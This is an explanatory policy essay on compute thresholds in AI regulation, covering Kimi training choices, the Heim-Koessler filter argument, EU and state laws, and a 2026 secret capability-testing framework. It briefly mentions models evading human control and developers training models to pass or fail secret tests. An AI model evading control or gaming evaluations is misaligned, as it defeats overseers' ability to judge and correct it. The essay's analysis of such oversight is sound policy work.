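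Moonshot had not intended to teach the model to hack. According to Maier, the company noticed the model getting better at it as the later training was scaled up, and traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks. A version trained with both included solved 90.5 per cent of the test, so removing them lowered the score by 9.5 points.

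A compute threshold would treat these two versions alike, because leaving out a small part of the data hardly changes the number of operations. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of data affects risk separately from compute, though the effect was modest. The released model still failed only 19 per cent of the tasks, and most of the skill apparently came with general programming ability. That gives some support to people who expect danger to rise with general capability, but here the increase came after the main training run.

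Moonshot made the cuts because it did not want a freely available model to extend what AI could do in cyberattacks. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. No rule required the company to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks, and it chose what to remove and how much.

### Developers outside the United States

The strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* says that Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 each took the lead among open models before K3 did. The US government has little power to make a developer in Beijing report its training runs. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 would therefore have applied to many American companies but probably to none of these models.

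American companies use these models anyway. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6. Cursor is within American jurisdiction, but a company that builds on downloaded weights does not have to repeat the original training. Its training operations would probably total far less than any threshold meant for frontier models, unless the rule also counted the original developer's operations.

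The order tried to reach foreign developers through their suppliers, by having American cloud companies report foreign customers under section 4.2(c). For example, a developer in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and officials could have learned from such a report who was training the model. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can measure a customer's use of compute without seeing the model's design or data. Without seeing these, the company could not have told officials what the model was able to do.

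Falcon was also far too small to trigger the clause. The clause would not have covered a developer that trained on its own chips or rented them from a Chinese cloud company. It would have given the government some information about foreign training runs, but only about very large ones on American clouds.

### The consultation on open weights

The order dealt with open models separately by telling the Department of Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time.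 It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act, possibly with restrictions, if the risks grew.

The order's reporting duty could have supplied little of that evidence, because the open models were all below its threshold. But the government can study an open model without a developer's report. It can download the weights and run its own tests, whatever country the model comes from and however much compute was used to train it. By then everyone else can download the weights too, and AISI describes the risk from openly releasing a dangerous model as irreversible.

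## What a threshold can do as a first filter, and what has replaced it

Training compute is too loosely linked to risk to settle how dangerous any one model is, but a regulator can still use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute as an initial filter, meaning an easy first test, with later tests used to judge how dangerous the selected models are.

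### A worked example

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 5 of them are dangerous. Twenty models exceed a compute threshold, including 4 of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Below the threshold | 1 | 979 | 980 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

A regulator who used the threshold alone to decide which models to ban would do badly, because only 20 per cent of the models above it are dangerous. The regulator would ban 16 harmless models and allow 1 dangerous one, making 17 errors. Calling all 1,000 models safe without examining any would produce only 5 errors.

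But the same threshold is a good guide to where testers should look. With it, they can find 4 of the 5 dangerous models by examining 20. If they picked 20 at random, they would find 0.1 dangerous models on average. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani's doubt in 2023 about judging individual models is therefore compatible with Heim and Koessler's case for a filter.

These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which also change over time. If cheaper training moves 3 of the 5 dangerous models below the threshold, the filter catches only 40 per cent of them. If 200 models have crossed the threshold by then, the testers have ten times as many models to test and find half as many dangerous ones. Even in the original example, if the tests detect only 3 of the 4 dangerous models above the threshold, the whole procedure finds 3 out of 5. A filter also gives no warning about a model it misses,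 which is a serious weakness if one such model could do catastrophic harm.

### Why compute, and what Hooker would use instead

Heim and Koessler's main practical argument is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and has to do so anyway to budget for it. The developer can therefore protect the weights against theft from the first day of training. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release.

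Heim and Koessler also think compute is harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting the training compute weakens the whole model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without learning trade secrets. A high threshold also spares small companies and academics, though less so each year as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, which they priced at $70 million, would cost about $26 million three years later.

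Heim and Koessler conclude from this that cruder measurements should trigger lighter duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Compute can justify requiring a company to report a model and test it. It should generally not determine which safeguards the company must then adopt, except for a few precautions that the company can drop if tests show they are unnecessary. They would not use compute at all for problems such as copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring, which models of any size can cause.

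Other fields already use filters like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and makes a fuller assessment only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The platform rule is the closer parallel because a platform's size, like a model's training compute, mostly shows where damage would matter, while a contaminant's concentration is part of what causes the damage.

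Heim and Koessler were partly answering Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds. Hooker proposed changes that would keep some form of threshold. She suggested replacing the fixed number with one that changes each year to cover, for example, only the top few per cent of that year's models. She also suggested an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

A moving threshold would keep the workload manageable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, there will be 235 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030, but only about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. But a moving threshold measures a model relative to other models. A dangerous level of skill at making weapons remains dangerous when fifty models have it, yet most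 of those models would by then have dropped below the threshold.

An index could follow risk more closely, but any part that depends on test results or user numbers becomes available only after training. Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of lacking nuance, yet they also recommend combining measures, adding capability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. They still disagree with Hooker mainly about the first step, which they think has to rest on something regulators can measure early and easily.

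### What became of the order's reports

The reporting duty had taken effect by January 2024, when the White House announced that the Department of Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report information to it, including their safety test results.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The order had allowed the department to replace its interim thresholds, but the proposal kept 10^26 for general models. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

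Grok-3 came out four weeks after the order was revoked. Companies may still have had something to report while the order was in force, because it also covered planned and current training. A cluster with twice the computing power of the order's reporting threshold, running at half its peak speed, would need about 53 days for Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. xAI therefore very probably began the training before the order was revoked.

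The number of models above 10^26 has certainly grown since, but any exact count is partly guesswork because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a cautious scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. It counts only notable models that involve a new training run. For example, it counts DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was made from, DeepSeek-V3, as one. A law that treated every released version as a separate model would therefore cover more.

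Very little is known about what officials did with the reports. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such business information confidential, and the government has not published the contents. The three authors hoped the registry would give officials a better view of the risks. It may have done so for about a year, but outsiders cannot check.

They worried that the registry might lead to licensing, but it ended before it could. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a stricter rule that also used a compute threshold. This rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

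### Laws that kept a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

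The Act therefore attaches heavier duties than the US order did to a threshold ten times lower, the reverse of what Heim and Koessler's rule would suggest. They still judged the Act mostly consistent with their advice. One reason to agree is that the 10^25 threshold does not alone determine which models the duties cover. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, based on factors such as the number of users and test results. This lets European regulators deal with the one dangerous model that the filter missed in the example, provided they hear about it.

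The Act also treats fine-tuning differently. It suggests counting all the computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Falcon 180B that would be about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, over a thousand times as many as the billion-token fine-tuning run described earlier would use. Small fine-tuning runs of the kind that worried Narayanan and colleagues would still not trigger those duties.

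California's SB 1047 was the most prominent US attempt to attach heavy duties to a compute threshold. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state could have sued developers that failed to meet these duties.

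Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. His first objection would apply to any filter, since every filter misses something. It is a stronger objection to SB 1047 than to the federal order, because the bill used its threshold to decide who had to adopt safeguards, not only who had to report.

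Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Bommasani as one of the lead authors. The report found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on the cost of making a model, but advised against relying on compute alone for most purposes. It described risk evaluations and a model's observed effects as promising additions, though difficult to use in practice. This is compatible with what Bommasani co-wrote in 2023 and close to Heim and Koessler's position.

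California's next law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, only partly followed this advice. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2026, those companies had to publish their safety policies, describe their risk assessments when releasing a model and report serious incidents to the state. The revenue test protects small companies, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. However, the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year, starting in 2027.

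New York's RAISE Act combines compute and revenue in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

### The capability threshold of June 2026

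On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that sets up a capability threshold, based on what a model can do in tests. The order does not mention training compute. Officials were to develop a classified set of tests of models' cyberattack and defence skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

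Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it early. All of this is voluntary, and the order says nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing.

A test of hacking skill measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations. It could distinguish two versions of a model with the same pre-training compute, such as Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and it does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But it covers only cyber skills, while Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control.

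The test also comes late because it needs a working model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A review just before release can do little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. With a report on planned training, officials would at least have known that such a model was coming.

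Heim and Koessler had recommended using compute to choose which models to examine and capability tests to decide what to do about them. The June order keeps the tests but drops the compute filter, so the government depends on developers to come forward. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) cited people familiar with the framework, who said it applied to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber skills. They expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, and warned that companies and officials might interpret the phrase differently. The 10^26 threshold left much less room for interpretation because any developer could calculate whether a model exceeded it.

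The framework's treatment of open models is also uncertain. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three unnamed people, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempted them. Eight days later, PYMNTS (2026) wrote in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* that the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models.

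Outsiders have to rely on such accounts because the White House has kept the document secret. On 3 August it announced that the framework was final but did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of government records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it. No news of its release has appeared since.

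The test questions should stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail them. This does not explain why the procedure is secret too. The secrecy also favours companies that officials have briefed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

How voluntary the reviews are is also disputed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export-control entry for model weights, but Commerce could not use it because the administration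 had rescinded the rule, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as de facto licensing. The latter adds that Biden's requirements were small by comparison. The order's text contradicts this description, but a company that has seen a competitor lose market access has a strong reason to volunteer. Narayanan and colleagues had feared that a compute registry would lead to licensing. Something close to licensing arrived 17 months after the registry ended, through export controls and capability tests.

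The newest federal measures use no threshold. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards were to follow in January. These commitments apply only to those six companies, so they would not cover a dangerous model from another company, however much compute that company had used.
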